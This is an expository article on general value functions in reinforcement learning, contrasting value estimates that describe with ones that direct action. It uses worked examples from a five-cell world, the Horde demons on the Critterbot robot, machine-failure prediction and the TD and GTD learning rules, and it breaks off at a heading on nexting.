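# General value functions as predictive knowledge: when a value estimate describes and when it directs

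## Value functions, and the difference between describing and directing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Almost all of its methods rely on value functions, which estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. A general value function (GVF) applies the same mathematics and learning rules to some other signal, such as the light falling on a robot's sensor or the current its motors will draw. Researchers use GVFs to build knowledge of the world from many small predictions. Although both kinds of estimate are learned in the same way, an estimate of future reward normally guides what the program does, while an estimate of future motor current may have no effect on its behavior.

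### A world with five cells

The agent is the program that learns and acts, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Murphy (2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. It has five cells in a column. The top and bottom cells end the run, and the three between them are numbered 1 to 3 from the top. The agent can move up or down. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 for every other move.

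A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always go down" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin in every cell". Once the policy is fixed, it makes sense to ask how much reward lies ahead. The usual measure is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ means a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step.

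The state value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The first action need not be one that $\pi$ would ever choose. For example, if $\pi$ always goes down, an agent that goes up from cell 2 reaches cell 1, then goes down three times and receives the reward on the fourth move. The action value of "up" in cell 2 is therefore $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

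With $\gamma = 0.9$, the action values for the two policies come out as follows.

| Cell | Action | Value if the agent then always goes down | Value if the agent then tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | down | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 2 | up | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 2 | down | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | up | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 3 | down | 1 | 1 |

In the coin-tossing column, each state value is the average of the two action values in that cell, which gives $v_1 = 0.45v_2$, $v_2 = 0.45v_1 + 0.45v_3$ and $v_3 = 0.5 + 0.45v_2$. The solution is roughly 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67, and the action values follow from these state values.

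Each figure in the table is a prediction that can be right or wrong. For example, if an agent started many runs by moving down from cell 2 and chose every later move by coin toss, its average return would be about 0.60.

But correct values are not always enough to guide a choice, even in a world this small. Murphy gives the example of cell 2 when $\gamma = 1$, so that a late reward counts as much as an early one. Both actions then have a value of 1 under the best policy, because the agent eventually reaches the goal either way. These values give the agent no reason to go down rather than up.

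### Prediction and control

Prediction and control are easy to confuse in reinforcement learning. Prediction means estimating the return of a given policy, while control means finding a better policy, typically by choosing the action with the highest estimated return.

The coin-tossing column solves a prediction problem. An agent could store that column, correct to two decimal places, and go on tossing coins. If it instead takes the action with the highest stored value in each cell, called the greedy action, it chooses "down" in all three cells. This rule changes the agent's behaviour without changing any of the stored values.

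The agent then alternates between the two problems. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that the greedy policy does at least as well as the old one from every state. But the coin-tossing column is now out of date, because it gives the values of a policy the agent has dropped. Predicting again for the new policy gives the "always down" column. The agent already takes the greedy actions under those values, so the process stops, and the policy is optimal.

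Learning values and using them to select actions are distinct steps, though they can be hard to tell apart because working software often alternates between them at every move. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018), which uses reinforcement learning to model how emotion relates to learning, treats them as "separate processes".

Choosing the highest number is also only one way of using a value. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, compare two families of methods that neuroscientists borrow to model animal behaviour. In value-based methods the agent consults its action values whenever it acts. In policy-gradient methods the agent stores the policy itself, as a set of adjustable parameters $\theta$, and consults no values when it acts. Some modellers had hoped that the second family would let them do without value altogether.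 Fox and Loewenstein answer that value comes back in the learning rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the change in the parameters that would raise the expected return $J$ fastest. On the right, the gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely, and the action value $Q$ scales the step in that direction. In REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, the agent uses the return it collected as a rough sample of $Q$, adjusts the policy, and discards the sample.

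One agent can choose its next action by comparing two value estimates and taking the larger, while another can use the same estimates to train the policy that chooses its actions. Both have to count as "using" a value to choose actions.

### Correcting one prediction with the next

The obvious way to estimate a return is to run the policy to the end, add up the rewards, and average over many runs. Temporal-difference learning does not wait that long. It corrects a prediction towards the next signal plus the next prediction:

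$$\delta = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t), \qquad V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta$$

$V$ is the current estimate, $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the estimate for the current state is 2. The agent moves, receives a signal of 1, and lands in a state whose estimate is 4. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5, the new estimate of the return is $1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$. The error is $3 - 2 = 1$, so with a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the first state rises by $0.1 \times 1$ to 2.1.

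The 4 in this sum is a guess and may be a bad one. The method still works because the return has the same structure as the update. The return from now equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step. Estimates that satisfy this relation on average in every state are correct. Murphy notes that, under suitable conditions, the estimates converge to the correct values when the agent keeps a separate entry for each state, but that they can diverge when a neural network produces them.

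This calculation doesn't compare actions or show which one to take. The new estimate would be 2.1 whether the signal of 1 was a reward, a unit of light or an amp of motor current.

Things get more delicate with Q-learning, a temporal-difference method for action values, because its update contains a maximum, $m$, the highest estimate among the actions available next:

$$m = \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1},a), \qquad Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,(R_{t+1} + \gamma m)$$

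Murphy runs this on the five-cell world with a step size of 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and all estimates starting at zero. The agent mostly takes the greedy action and sometimes a random one. After the first run, going down from cell 3 has a value of 1. Discounted by $\gamma$, this gives going down from cell 2 a value of 0.9 in the second run, and going down from cell 1 a value of 0.81 in the third. In the fourth run, the agent makes a bad move, up from cell 2 to cell 1. The update sets the value of that move to $0.9 \times 0.81$, or 0.73, which is what it would be worth if the agent took the best action from then on.

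Here the agent has learned about one policy, called the target policy, while following another, called the behaviour policy. This is off-policy learning. The maximum in the learning rule determines which policy the estimate is about, but it does not make the estimate an instruction to maximise. The estimates would converge on the same "always down" column even if the agent tossed a coin for every move, so long as it kept trying every action in every cell.

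### Inventory or shopping list

Philosophers distinguish between representations that describe and those that direct, and the distinction fits value functions fairly well. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 example of a grocery list, which can be used either for shopping or as an inventory of what is in the bag. If the list and the bag disagree, the bag is wrong in the first case and the list is wrong in the second. In Anscombe's version, a man whose list says "butter" comes home with margarine, and it would be absurd for him to fix this by crossing out "butter". But if a detective who was following him and recording what he bought had written "butter", changing the word would correct the mistake.

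Millikan calls a shopping list directive and an inventory descriptive. The two can contain identical words, so reading a list isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) says that descriptive states carry information about the world, while directive states shape what a system does. Ward allows that one state may do both, and Millikan argues that some simple animal signals, such as the dance of the honey bee, do both.

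An action value seems to be both a forecast and a recommendation. It looks descriptive because, when the estimate is 2 and the evidence points to 3, the learning rule corrects the estimate and does nothing to make the world produce a 2. The same value looks directive once a greedy agent uses it, because the agent chooses the action with the highest value.

One way to separate describing from directing is to keep the values and change the rule the agent uses to act on them. If the agent chooses the *lowest* value in each cell of the "always down" column, it goes up from everywhere and leaves by the top with no reward. The column is still just as accurate about what would happen if the agent went down. An engineer might use this rule to keep a robot out of the bottom cell.

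One can fairly reply that the designer picks the reward to mark what the agent ought to achieve, so an agent that minimises it has misused its values. But then the direction comes from the choice of reward, not from the mathematical form, and GVFs offer a way to check this. Suppose a lamp flashes when the agent enters the bottom cell, and the table predicts discounted flashes instead of discounted reward. Every entry stays the same, but the entries don't determine whether the agent should seek the lamp, avoid it or ignore it.

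The claim under test is that a quantity with the form of an action value only describes until something uses it to choose actions, either directly or by training the policy that chooses them. Its use, rather than its form, would make it directive. The claim would be weakened if such a quantity, merely by being learned, steered an agent with no mechanism for reading it. It would also need amending if a value estimate could be directive while unused, because of what its designers or its evolutionary history made it for.

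The first evidence comes from robots and simulated agents. Some learned predictions without acting on them, while others used predictions to trigger a response or train a policy. Interventions on the value estimates inside a trained network come next, followed by philosophical accounts of what makes a representation directive.

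## What the definition of a general value function leaves open

In the five-cell world, predicting flashes of a lamp instead of reward left every entry in the table unchanged, because the lamp flashed exactly when the reward arrived. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) gives a definition that covers any signal, whether or not it coincides with reward. Horde is a robot-learning architecture made up of many small learners, called demons, each of which learns one GVF.

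### The four question functions

A GVF takes a state and an action, as an ordinary action value does. It also has four further inputs, which the designer is free to choose:

$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a,\ A_{t+1:T-1}\sim\pi,\ T\sim\gamma\,\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k) + z(S_T)$$

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, then follows the policy $\pi$ until some stopping time $T$. The total for this run is the sum of $r$ evaluated at the state reached at each step, including the last, plus $z$ evaluated at the final state. The GVF is the average total over many such runs.

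The policy $\pi$ is the target policy, which the agent may never follow for more than a few steps in a row.

The function $r$ supplies the signal to add up. Sutton and colleagues call it a pseudo-reward, and later writers call it the cumulant. Murphy's examples are whether a loud bang has just occurred and whether a tree is visible in an image.

The continuation function $\gamma$ determines when the adding stops. On arrival in state $s$, it stops with probability $1-\gamma(s)$, but the robot drives on. Sutton and colleagues, who call $\gamma$ the termination function, give the example of a race. One question about the race can stop at the halfway mark, and another can stop when the racer comes home for dinner, which the racer's spouse may care about more.

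The terminal value $z$ is a final amount that depends on where the run stopped, such as +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one.

Together these four question functions determine what the GVF is about. They can be arbitrary and need not relate to the reward the agent is trying to collect. An ordinary action value is the special case in which they match the agent's own task. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) instead starts from an action value and replaces the reward function with a cumulant function.

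If $\gamma$ is the same in every state, this random stopping amounts to ordinary discounting. When $\gamma$ varies from state to state, the weight on each signal is the product of the continuation factors before it. White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, writes the return in this form, with $C$ here for the cumulant:

$$G_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}C_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2}C_{t+3} + \cdots$$

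White's definition has no separate terminal value, but this loses no generality, since a designer can get the same expected total by setting $C(s) = r(s) + (1-\gamma(s))\,z(s)$. Because no continuation factor exceeds 1, however, a later cumulant can never have more weight than an earlier one. A designer who wants to predict only the sensor reading at some future event can work around this restriction by keeping the cumulant at zero until the event happens.

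### The Bellman equation

The definition looks ahead to the end of a run, but a learner needs a relation between one step and the next. To get it, split off the first step of the total. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and adds $r(s')$. With probability $1-\gamma(s')$ the run stops there and adds $z(s')$. Otherwise the agent draws its next action $a'$ from $\pi$, and what remains is a new return starting from $s'$ and $a'$, with expected value $q(s',a')$. Averaging over these possibilities gives the GVF's Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

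$$q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[\,r(s') + (1-\gamma(s'))\,z(s') + \gamma(s')\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,q(s',a')\right]$$

The cumulant enters this equation only as a number in a sum, and nothing marks more of it as better. One way to check is to reverse the signs of $r$ and $z$ while keeping the target policy fixed. Every value then changes sign too, and the equation still balances. A demon that predicts light and a demon that predicts the negative of light have equally good definitions, and each can be as accurate as the other. (A maximum does enter if the designer makes the target policy greedy with respect to the GVF's own estimates, as Sutton and colleagues did for some of their demons.)

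The learning rules for ordinary value functions need almost no change to work for GVFs. White replaces the reward with the cumulant and the constant discount with the continuation factor of the new state, and leaves the rest of each algorithm unchanged. *Predictive representations* (2024) compares three versions of the temporal-difference update that have the same structure but add up different cumulants: reward, visits to a particular state, and features of the states along the way. The last version learns successor features, which can help an agent with new tasks. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) likewise describes a GVF as changing what passes through the recursion while preserving its structure.

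Some cumulants would make little sense to maximise. White imagines an agent that drives a car and receives a constant negative reward at each time step to encourage it to arrive quickly. Separate GVFs could predict the car's fuel consumption, how often it gets too close to the car in front, and the temperature outside. A driver would normally want less of the first two. The temperature has no obvious connection with the trip, though it might be useful for some other purpose.

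### Three questions and their functions

The first two questions below come from Sutton and colleagues, and the third from White.

| Question | Target policy | Cumulant | Continuation factor | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many more moves will the game last? | The player's way of playing | 1 per move | 1 until the game ends, then 0 | 0 |
| How many steps remain before a collision? | Always drive forward | 1 per step | 1 until the front proximity sensor passes a threshold, then 0 | 0 |
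| How much power will the robot use before it reaches the light? | Follow the wall | Motor power at that step | 0.9875 until a light sensor saturates, then 0 | 0 |

In the game, the player's own reward might be +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every other move. If seven moves remain, the return for the GVF in the first row is 7, regardless of who wins.

Sutton and colleagues tried the collision question on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped mobile robot with three wheels, using time steps of about 30 milliseconds. A prediction of 50 would therefore mean that the robot would reach an obstacle in about 1.5 seconds if it drove straight ahead. The robot can learn this without always driving ahead, and in the experiment its behaviour policy cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting.

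For the power question, White multiplied voltage by current for each of the Critterbot's three motors and summed the absolute values. With steps of a tenth of a second, a factor of 0.9875 gives an average run of $1/(1-0.9875) = 80$ steps, or eight seconds, if the robot doesn't reach the light first. So the question is about power use until the robot reaches the light or a horizon of roughly eight seconds ends. If the motors drew a steady 2,000 units with no light ahead, the answer would be 160,000. White's demon captured about 88% of the variance in the returns.

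*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) used an earlier version of this question, with a horizon of about two seconds and a continuation factor of 0.1 at the light instead of 0. A little of the power that the robot used after reaching the light therefore still counted. A small change to $\gamma$ changes the question slightly, even though the robot, the motors and the cumulant are the same.

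The definition of a general value function leaves open whether a large prediction is desirable. Sutton and colleagues also trained a demon to predict how many steps one of the Critterbot's wheels needs to come to rest if the robot keeps choosing "stop". As in the collision question, the cumulant is 1, the terminal value is 0, and the continuation factor is 1 until a sensor reading crosses a threshold. Only the policy and the sensor condition differ. Someone worried about crashes would want a large number from the collision demon and a small number from the stopping demon, but the question functions don't include that preference.

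### One table at a junction

Suppose a robot comes to a junction and has a GVF for light with $\gamma = 0.5$. If it goes left, its light sensor will read 0, 0 and 8 over the next three steps. If it goes right, the readings will be 1, 0 and 0. Both corridors are dark after that. The two values are:

$$q(\text{left}) = 0 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 8 = 2, \qquad q(\text{right}) = 1 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0 = 1$$

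Working backwards with the Bellman equation gives the same answer for "left". Just before the bright reading, the value is 8. One step earlier it is $0 + 0.5 \times 8 = 4$, and at the junction it is $0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$.

An engineer could connect these two numbers to any of four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it does with the values | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Logger | Writes 2 and 1 to a file | The robot tosses a coin to choose its turn |
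| Maximiser | Picks the action with the larger value | The robot goes left, towards the bright light |
| Minimiser | Picks the action with the smaller value | The robot goes right |
| Alarm set at 1.5 | Compares the value of the chosen turn with 1.5 | The robot tosses a coin, and the alarm sounds if it is about to go left |

The numbers are identical and equally accurate in all four cases. Even the minimiser would make sense for a robot carrying undeveloped photographic film, which light would ruin.

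Reversing the sign of every light reading changes the values to −2 and −1. A maximiser with this new table goes right, as the minimiser did with the old one. The turn depends on both the table and the mechanism, so someone watching the robot turn right couldn't tell which combination was inside it.

The choice of question still affects what the robot does. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the bright reading contributes only $0.09 \times 8 = 0.72$, so going right has the higher value and the maximiser chooses it. The ranking of the two actions switches at a $\gamma$ of about 0.35. A designer can therefore change which way the robot turns by changing what the GVF predicts, without changing the maximiser.

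The mechanism can also affect the table if the robot keeps learning. Suppose someone switches off the lamp in the left corridor, so that the correct value for "left" is now 0, but both robots still estimate it as 2. The maximiser goes left, finds no light, and lowers its estimate over repeated visits through temporal-difference learning. The minimiser keeps its estimate of 2 because it always goes right and never gets the experience it needs to correct the same error.

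### What makes an estimate accurate

Sutton and colleagues want to use value functions as a general format for knowledge. Part of the appeal, they write, is that value functions have "an explicit semantics, a clear notion of truth grounded in sensorimotor interaction". The question functions and the workings of the world together determine the quantity $q$, whether or not anyone knows what it is. The agent has an estimate, $\hat q$, which is accurate to the extent that its numbers match those of $q$. One way to score the mismatch is the average squared error over some distribution of states and actions:

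$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(q(s,a) - \hat q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

Experimenters can rarely measure this error exactly. They can compare a prediction with the return that follows, but that return is only one sample of the average that the GVF defines.

The score also depends on how much weight each state and action gets. An estimate of time to collision might be excellent in the middle of a room and poor near the walls. The four question functions don't determine these weights, so two people could agree on the correct values and still disagree about which of two estimates is better overall. A natural way to decide would be to consider how they plan to use the estimate.

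The stopping demon illustrates this semantics. It learned how long the wheel took to stop while the Critterbot was on carpet. The experimenters then suspended the robot in the air and later put it on a wooden floor. Each change altered the true stopping time, and the demon adapted its predictions to match. The demon is in the position of Anscombe's detective, whose list was wrong if it differed from what the shopper bought.

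The agent's estimate also depends on a second set of choices, the answer functions. These are the features the agent uses to describe its situation, the behaviour policy that produces its experience, and the rate of trace decay, which controls how far back along its recent path the agent spreads each correction. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) makes the same division, between question parameters and answer parameters. The two sets cover what a prediction is about and how the agent learns it, but not what the agent should do with it.

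Sutton and colleagues made "only suggestive comments about how such knowledge could be used", which they call an important limitation. Their suggestions include handing control of the robot to a single demon's learned policy, or using predicted impact and stopping times to vary how the robot behaves.

They say that value functions provide a semantics for control as well as prediction. This doesn't put direction back into the format, because they get from prediction to control by building a greedy policy from the values, the same separate step as in the five-cell world.

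### Predicting machine failure without an agent

In *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) define general value functions without actions, rewards in the reinforcement-learning sense or any notion of optimality. They predict how long a machine will keep running, which engineers call its remaining useful life, and what kind of fault will eventually stop it. They model the machine as a process that moves from state to state until it enters a failure state and stays there.

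For a machine's remaining life, the cumulant is 1 on every step up to and including the one on which the machine fails, and the continuation factor then drops to 0. For each type of fault, the cumulant is 1 on the step when the machine fails in that way and 0 on every other step. If the continuation factor is 1 until failure, the return is 1 for a machine that fails in that way and 0 for one that doesn't, so the expected return is the probability of that fault.

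Yan and colleagues had a practical reason for using GVFs, which is that temporal-difference learning can also use incomplete records of a machine's life. A conventional supervised model learns from machines observed until failure, since only then is it known how much life was left at each earlier moment, and such records can be scarce. With temporal-difference learning, if a machine is still running one step later, its expected remaining life now is one step plus its expected remaining life then. The network's current estimate can be used for the second part.

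The paper compares this method with two others, all using the same kind of convolutional network to process the sensor readings. The Monte Carlo method learned directly from complete outcomes. The health-index method reduced the readings to a single measure of wear and projected when it would cross a failure threshold. The paper reports the error in predicted remaining life as a fraction of the machine's total life.

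The first test used simulated machines with two types of fault. Training and validation used 600 machines, and testing used another 600, which gave about 144,000 test predictions. With complete records, the average error was 0.062 for temporal-difference learning, 0.072 for Monte Carlo and 0.137 for the health index. Temporal-difference learning was also better than Monte Carlo at identifying the fault, scoring 0.85 against 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

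The second test used C-MAPSS, a NASA benchmark of simulated turbofan engines. Its four subsets have either one or six operating conditions and either one or two types of fault. With complete records, temporal-difference learning had a lower error than Monte Carlo on all four. The health index had the lowest error on the simplest subset, at 0.211 compared with 0.224 for temporal-difference learning. Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning were almost equally good at identifying faults.

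The gap was much larger when Yan and colleagues cut the training records into short fragments, removed the engines' identities and kept only part of the collection. These are the errors in remaining life with 10% and 50% of the fragments:

| Operating conditions | Fault types | Temporal-difference, 10% | Monte Carlo, 10% | Temporal-difference, 50% | Monte Carlo, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.228 | 0.410 | 0.295 | 0.310 |
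| 6 | 1 | 0.257 | 0.633 | 0.238 | 0.597 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.248 | 0.653 | 0.261 | 0.551 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.244 | 0.618 | 0.211 | 0.612 |

Monte Carlo could learn only from fragments that included a failure, and the third row had just 14 of these at 10%. The near-tie in the first row at 50% is harder to interpret because the temporal-difference results there varied a lot between training runs.

The C-MAPSS figures may be somewhat optimistic because Yan and colleagues had no separate data for choosing between configurations, so they chose the ones with the lowest error on the test engines. They did this for all three methods, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual scores.

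These predictions clearly work as descriptions, and nothing in the experiments acted on them. Yan and colleagues leave the connection to maintenance decisions for future work. But this supports the claim about action values less than it may seem to, because the model has no actions. It makes one set of predictions for each state, and nobody would mistake "this engine has 40 cycles left" for a recommendation. An action value looks like a recommendation because each action the agent could take has its own value.

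### Why the form still matters

The junction example shows that the form of an action value isn't enough to direct behaviour. The form can still help, because an agent choosing between actions needs some idea of what would follow from each one and some way to rank them. A table with one number per action makes both easy.

With other predictions, the robot at the junction would have more to do before it could choose a turn, though the logger would be unaffected. If the robot only had predictions of how much light to expect from each place in the building, it would also need to work out which turn leads where. If it had separate predictions of light and power use for each turn, it couldn't rank the turns until someone decided how to weigh light against power use.

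Graves, Günther and Luo (2020) use this fit between GVFs and choice in *Affordance as general value function*. An affordance is a possibility for action that an animal or robot perceives in its surroundings, such as a gap it could pass through. They propose to model affordances as GVFs that predict how good the outcome of an action would be under a given policy. But a GVF's values measure how good an outcome is only if the cumulant is chosen to make them do so. A GVF for outside temperature could also have a separate value for every action, but none of those values would mean that the action was good.

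So an engineer who found a table like this inside an unfamiliar machine could reasonably suspect that the machine used it to choose actions. But the table alone wouldn't confirm this, or show whether the machine preferred high or low values.

The formal argument also assumes that the table is separate from whatever reads it, which may not be true in a neural network. In Yan and colleagues' network, the outputs for remaining life and fault type share an encoder, the part that turns sensor readings into features, so training either output changes the features available to the other. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* describes GVFs as a proxy that can guide an agent to retain useful information from its observations. An agent that learned to predict light might therefore act differently because its features had changed, even if it never compared the light predicted on the left with that on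 the right.

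## Robots that learned thousands of predictions and did not act on them

The first large experiments with GVFs avoided the problem of learned features shared with other parts of an agent. Between 2011 and 2014, a group at the University of Alberta ran thousands of demons on the Critterbot. In their main prediction experiments, they designed the features by hand and kept them fixed, so learning changed only each prediction's weights. They also wrote the rules that drove the robot, and those rules took no predictions as input.

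### Knowledge as prediction before Horde

The idea that knowledge might consist of predictions is much older than these robots. White traces it to work by Cunningham in 1972 and Becker in 1973. In 1991 Drescher simulated an infant with a movable hand, an eye and two objects on a grid. The program learned, among other things, what to expect when the hand closed around an object. It ran for a couple of hours before it used up the computer's memory.

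Predictive state representations, introduced in 2002, describe an agent's situation entirely by the likely results of tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "if I go forward twice, I will feel a bump each time". With the right small set of tests, an agent can work out the probability of every other test, but finding that set takes a difficult search.

Temporal-difference networks followed in 2005. Each node predicts either an observation or the output of another node. For example, one node might predict whether the robot would detect a bump if it went forward, and a second might predict what the first node's output would be after a left turn. The second node would then be predicting whether the robot would detect a bump if it turned left and went forward. A year later, researchers extended these networks to predictions about whole policies.

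According to White, these systems had handled only a few dozen predictions, mostly in small simulations. Horde also let one prediction build on another, but it made each demon a separate learner. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, one demon learns the probability of a bump within a few seconds of random movement, which is one way to define "near an obstacle". Another demon could then use that output as its terminal value to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle when it reaches the end of a wall.

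### Many demons and one stream of experience

At each step, Horde turns the robot's sensor readings into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Each demon has its own question, and it computes its prediction by multiplying the shared features by its own weights and adding up the results. The robot then acts, new readings arrive, and all the demons correct their weights using this same experience.

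Each step takes the same amount of computation and memory however long the robot has been running and however far ahead a demon is predicting. A program that predicts a sensor reading 80 steps ahead and waits for the outcome before learning must store 80 old feature vectors. A temporal-difference learner needs only the current features, the next features and a running summary of the past, so an eight-second prediction takes no more computation or memory than a half-second one.

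In *Scaling-Up Knowledge for a Cognizant Robot*, Degris and Modayil (2012) found that the time for one update grew linearly with the number of demons. Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops.

More complex learning methods would have been too slow. White compared temporal-difference learning with a least-squares method that often learns more from the same data, but whose computation grows with the square of the number of features. White estimated that with about 6,000 features, the least-squares method could update only one prediction in the tenth of a second available.

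### Learning about the policy the robot is following

The Alberta group made most of their features with tile coding. They divided a sensor's range into intervals and gave each interval a feature that is 1 when the reading falls inside that interval and 0 otherwise. Using several overlapping sets of intervals, each slightly offset from the others, let a demon make fine distinctions while still generalising between similar readings.

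If $x_t$ is the feature vector and $w$ the weight vector, the prediction is $w^\top x_t$. With features of 0 and 1, this is just the sum of the weights whose features are currently on. Linear TD(λ) learns the weights in three calculations:

$$\delta_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma\, w^\top x_{t+1} - w^\top x_t$$

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + x_t$$

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t$$

The error $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error from the five-cell world, with the cumulant $C$ in place of reward. The new term, the eligibility trace $e_t$, records which features have been on recently. It fades by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at each step, where the trace-decay rate $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.

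Suppose a robot passes three places, A, B and C, then sees a flash with a cumulant of 1, followed by darkness. Each place has its own feature, all weights start at 0, and $\gamma = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The cumulant is 0 on the moves from A to B and from B to C, so the error is 0 both times. On leaving C the error is 1. By then the trace is 1 for C, 0.72 for B and about 0.52 for A, so their weights rise to 0.1, 0.072 and 0.052. After one pass, all three weights have moved towards their correct values of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. With $\lambda = 0$, only C's weight would have changed on the first pass, and A's would have stayed at 0 until the third.

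This works well when the demon's target policy is also the policy driving the robot.

### Learning about a policy the robot is not following

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but its demons may be learning predictions about hundreds. A demon that predicts what would happen if the robot drove forward needs to learn from the moments when the robot happens to do so. GTD(λ), a method from the same research group, makes this possible by adding two things to TD(λ).

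One is the importance ratio, which is the probability of the action under the target policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the behaviour policy $b$:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(A_t \mid x_t)}{b(A_t \mid x_t)}$$

If the target policy always goes forward and the robot does so one time in ten, the ratio is 10 when the robot goes forward and 0 otherwise. The demon's updates therefore leave out all other actions and give each forward action ten times the weight.

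The ratio corrects for how often the robot takes each action but not for how often it visits each place. With shared weights, this can make plain temporal-difference learning diverge, as Baird showed in a well-known 1995 example.

In this example, a track has two places, near and far, and the cumulant is always 0, so the correct prediction is 0 everywhere. The demon has a single weight $w$, and the feature is 1 at the near place and 2 at the far place, so the demon predicts $w$ and $2w$. The target policy drives from the near place to the far place and then off the end, where the question stops. The behaviour policy drives forward from the near place only one time in ten and otherwise waits, but it always drives on from the far place. Here $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0$.

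When the robot leaves the near place, the error is $0.9 \times 2w - w = 0.8w$ and the ratio is 10, so the weight changes by $+8\alpha w$. When it leaves the far place, the error is $-2w$ and the feature is 2, so the weight changes by $-4\alpha w$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight grows by almost 4% on each trip, without limit. If the robot followed the target policy instead, both ratios would be 1, the changes would be $+0.8\alpha w$ and $-4\alpha w$, and the weight would shrink towards 0.

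The trouble is that raising $w$ to bring the near prediction up to the far one raises the far prediction twice as much. Trips through the far place would normally correct this, but here the robot makes too few of them.

GTD(λ) therefore adds a second weight vector, $h$, which learns to predict the temporal-difference error from the features:

$$e_t = \rho_t\,(x_t + \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1})$$

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left[\delta_t\, e_t - \gamma(1-\lambda)(e_t^\top h)\, x_{t+1}\right]$$

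$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha_h\left[\delta_t\, e_t - (h^\top x_t)\, x_t\right]$$

The extra term in the update of $w$ accounts for how changing the weights also changes the next prediction. On the track, the robot spends ten steps at the near place for each step at the far place. Over those eleven steps, the sum of $\delta e$ is $8w - 4w = 4w$ and the sum of the squared features is $10 + 4 = 14$. If $h$ learns quickly, it therefore settles near $4w/14$, or $0.29w$. The extra term on the forward move is then $0.9 \times 10 \times 0.29w \times 2$, which is about $5.1w$. The total change for the trip becomes $(8 - 4 - 5.1)\alpha w = -1.1\alpha w$, so the weight now shrinks to the correct value.

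All of this still takes time proportional to the number of features. If $h$ starts at 0 and $\alpha_h$ is also 0, the extra term disappears and the method is off-policy TD(λ) again, with the same risk of divergence.

### Time to an obstacle and time to stop

Sutton and colleagues began with the collision and stopping questions described earlier, which could matter for a robot's safety. Each experiment used a single demon and an algorithm closely related to GTD(λ) that learns action values.

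For the obstacle question, the demon's only information about its surroundings was the front infrared sensor's reading, divided into 26 intervals. Sutton and colleagues compared the demon's predictions with the actual times that followed, in three ranges of the sensor's readings, and found the predictions accurate.

The demon for the stopping question received only the wheel's speed as input, divided into eight ranges. The robot alternated at fixed intervals between spinning at full speed and resting. The change from carpet to air came after 338 visits to the high-speed range, and the change to wood after 534.

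None of the demon's features showed what the robot was standing on, so the correct prediction changed while the features stayed the same. The demon could adjust to each change only by learning from its errors. With a step size of 0.1, each update moved the estimate roughly a tenth of the way to its new target. But the demon could store only one prediction for each speed, so learning about wood overwrote what it had learned about the air.

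The Critterbot followed the same schedule of spinning and resting on every surface, whatever the demon predicted, whereas a driver who noticed that the brakes were taking longer would start braking earlier.

### Nexting

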